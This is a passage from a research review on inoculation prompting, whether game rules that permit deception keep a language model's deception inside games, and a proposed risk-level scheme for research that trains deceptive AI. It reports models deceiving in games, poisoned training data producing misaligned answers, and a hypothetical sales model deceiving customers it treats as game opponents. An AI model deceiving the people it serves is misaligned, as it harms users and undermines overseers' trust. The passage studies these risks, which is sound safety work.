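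*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a more precise way to give permission. Developers attach the permitting instruction only to examples of the unwanted behaviour, and train on clean examples under other instructions. The method depends mainly on keeping bad examples out of the clean group. When some were mixed in, the model showed more of the unwanted behaviour at every error rate the researchers tested. Clean examples in the bad group did little harm.

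Developers using the technique must know before training begins which behaviour they want to contain, as *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues points out. This paper is separate from Tan and colleagues' paper, which has the same main title. In preliminary experiments, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually lost its original understanding of the instruction.

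### Whether the rules of a game could work as permission

A language model that plays Diplomacy normally has the rules in its prompt, including the rule that players may say anything they wish. That rule could work like the request for insecure code for a security class, by giving the model a reason to mislead opponents that has no bearing on how it should treat anyone else. This argument applies only to systems that read instructions, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not.

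Two features of games make the analogy more promising. First, in self-play and other reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own moves, and in several of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments permission worked better when models trained on their own answers. Second, language models readily mislead one another in games without special encouragement, so the rules of a game might avoid a weakness of other permission instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that those instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour in untrained models, and cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions which produce it more strongly tend to protect better.

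Other features of game training weaken the analogy. It often begins with imitation of other players, and permission worked less well under that condition. It can also run for a long time, and preliminary results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model might gradually stop treating the rules as the reason for its behaviour. There is little direct evidence. In a study by He and colleagues, training a model on games that permit deception had a clearer effect on how it deceived than on how much, but the study did not compare different rules.

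Researchers could extend the earlier comparison to training by giving three copies of a model the same game and rewards but different instructions, which permit deception, forbid it or don't mention it. If permission keeps deception inside the game, the copy allowed to bluff should be the most honest outside it, and the copy rewarded for forbidden bluffs should be the least honest. If all three copies change equally, the reward affects their honesty more than the instruction does.

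The analogy would fail most seriously if people described real tasks as games. A company might tell a sales model that it is competing against rival agents, that each sale earns a point and the highest score wins. The customer would not have agreed to play, but the model might respond to the score and the opponents. Looser cues may be enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

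For the same reason, a model trained on games could pass an honesty test that looks nothing like a game and still deceive in real tasks that resemble one. Researchers would need to ask the same questions in several forms, including some with scores, rounds and rivals, while making it clear that the task is real. If the model stayed honest in all of them, they could be much more confident that permission to deceive in training keeps the deception inside the game.

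### Deciding when to train a system to deceive

Such experiments require researchers to build models that may deceive people, and the law gives them considerable freedom to do so. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes filling this gap with four levels of risk, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

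They score each project from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to reverse, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the project's level, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Example | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
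| 1 | A program that plays Liar's Poker | Ethics approval and documentation |
| 2 | Cicero; a language model trained to play Werewolf | Restricted access and limits on published detail |
| 3 | Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models | Methods to detect and reduce the deception, monitoring and outside review |
| 4 | A system that hides corporate benefits in amendments to real bills | Notice to regulators, independent security audits and redacted publication |

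Starace and colleagues prefer controlled research to a ban because they think researchers need to build deceptive systems to learn how to detect them. They also think deceptive characters in games could teach players to recognise manipulation. Under their scheme, training a deceptive system is acceptable if the safeguards match the risk, and from level 3 upwards researchers must develop countermeasures alongside the system.

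The scheme ignores researchers' intentions, on the grounds that others can use a published method for any purpose. One can object that a defensive purpose should matter. A narrower objection comes from the experiments with permission, where a reason stated in the training data can greatly change what the model learns. That reason is part of the method, whatever the researcher privately intends, so a scheme based on what a system can do should take it into account.

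Placing game-playing models at level 2 also assumes that the deception stays mostly inside the game. Starace and colleagues consider that others could reuse the method elsewhere, but the safeguards they add at this level mainly control access and publication. Those safeguards would do little about a general-purpose model that had become less honest with its users. If tests found such a change, the project would fit level 3 better, because that level includes systems in which deceptive behaviour may emerge unpredictably.

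Starace and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Adoption would be voluntary, and researchers in a hurry to publish have a reason to avoid extra work. They also scored all eight of their published examples themselves, and rated their own research on deceptive game characters at level 2, so nobody yet knows whether independent reviewers would agree.

Starace and colleagues say that Cicero unambiguously counts as deceptive, but they use Ward and colleagues' definition, and the published exchanges do not settle whether Cicero meets it. They also concede that their scheme would not have flagged the project in advance, because Meta was trying to build an honest player.
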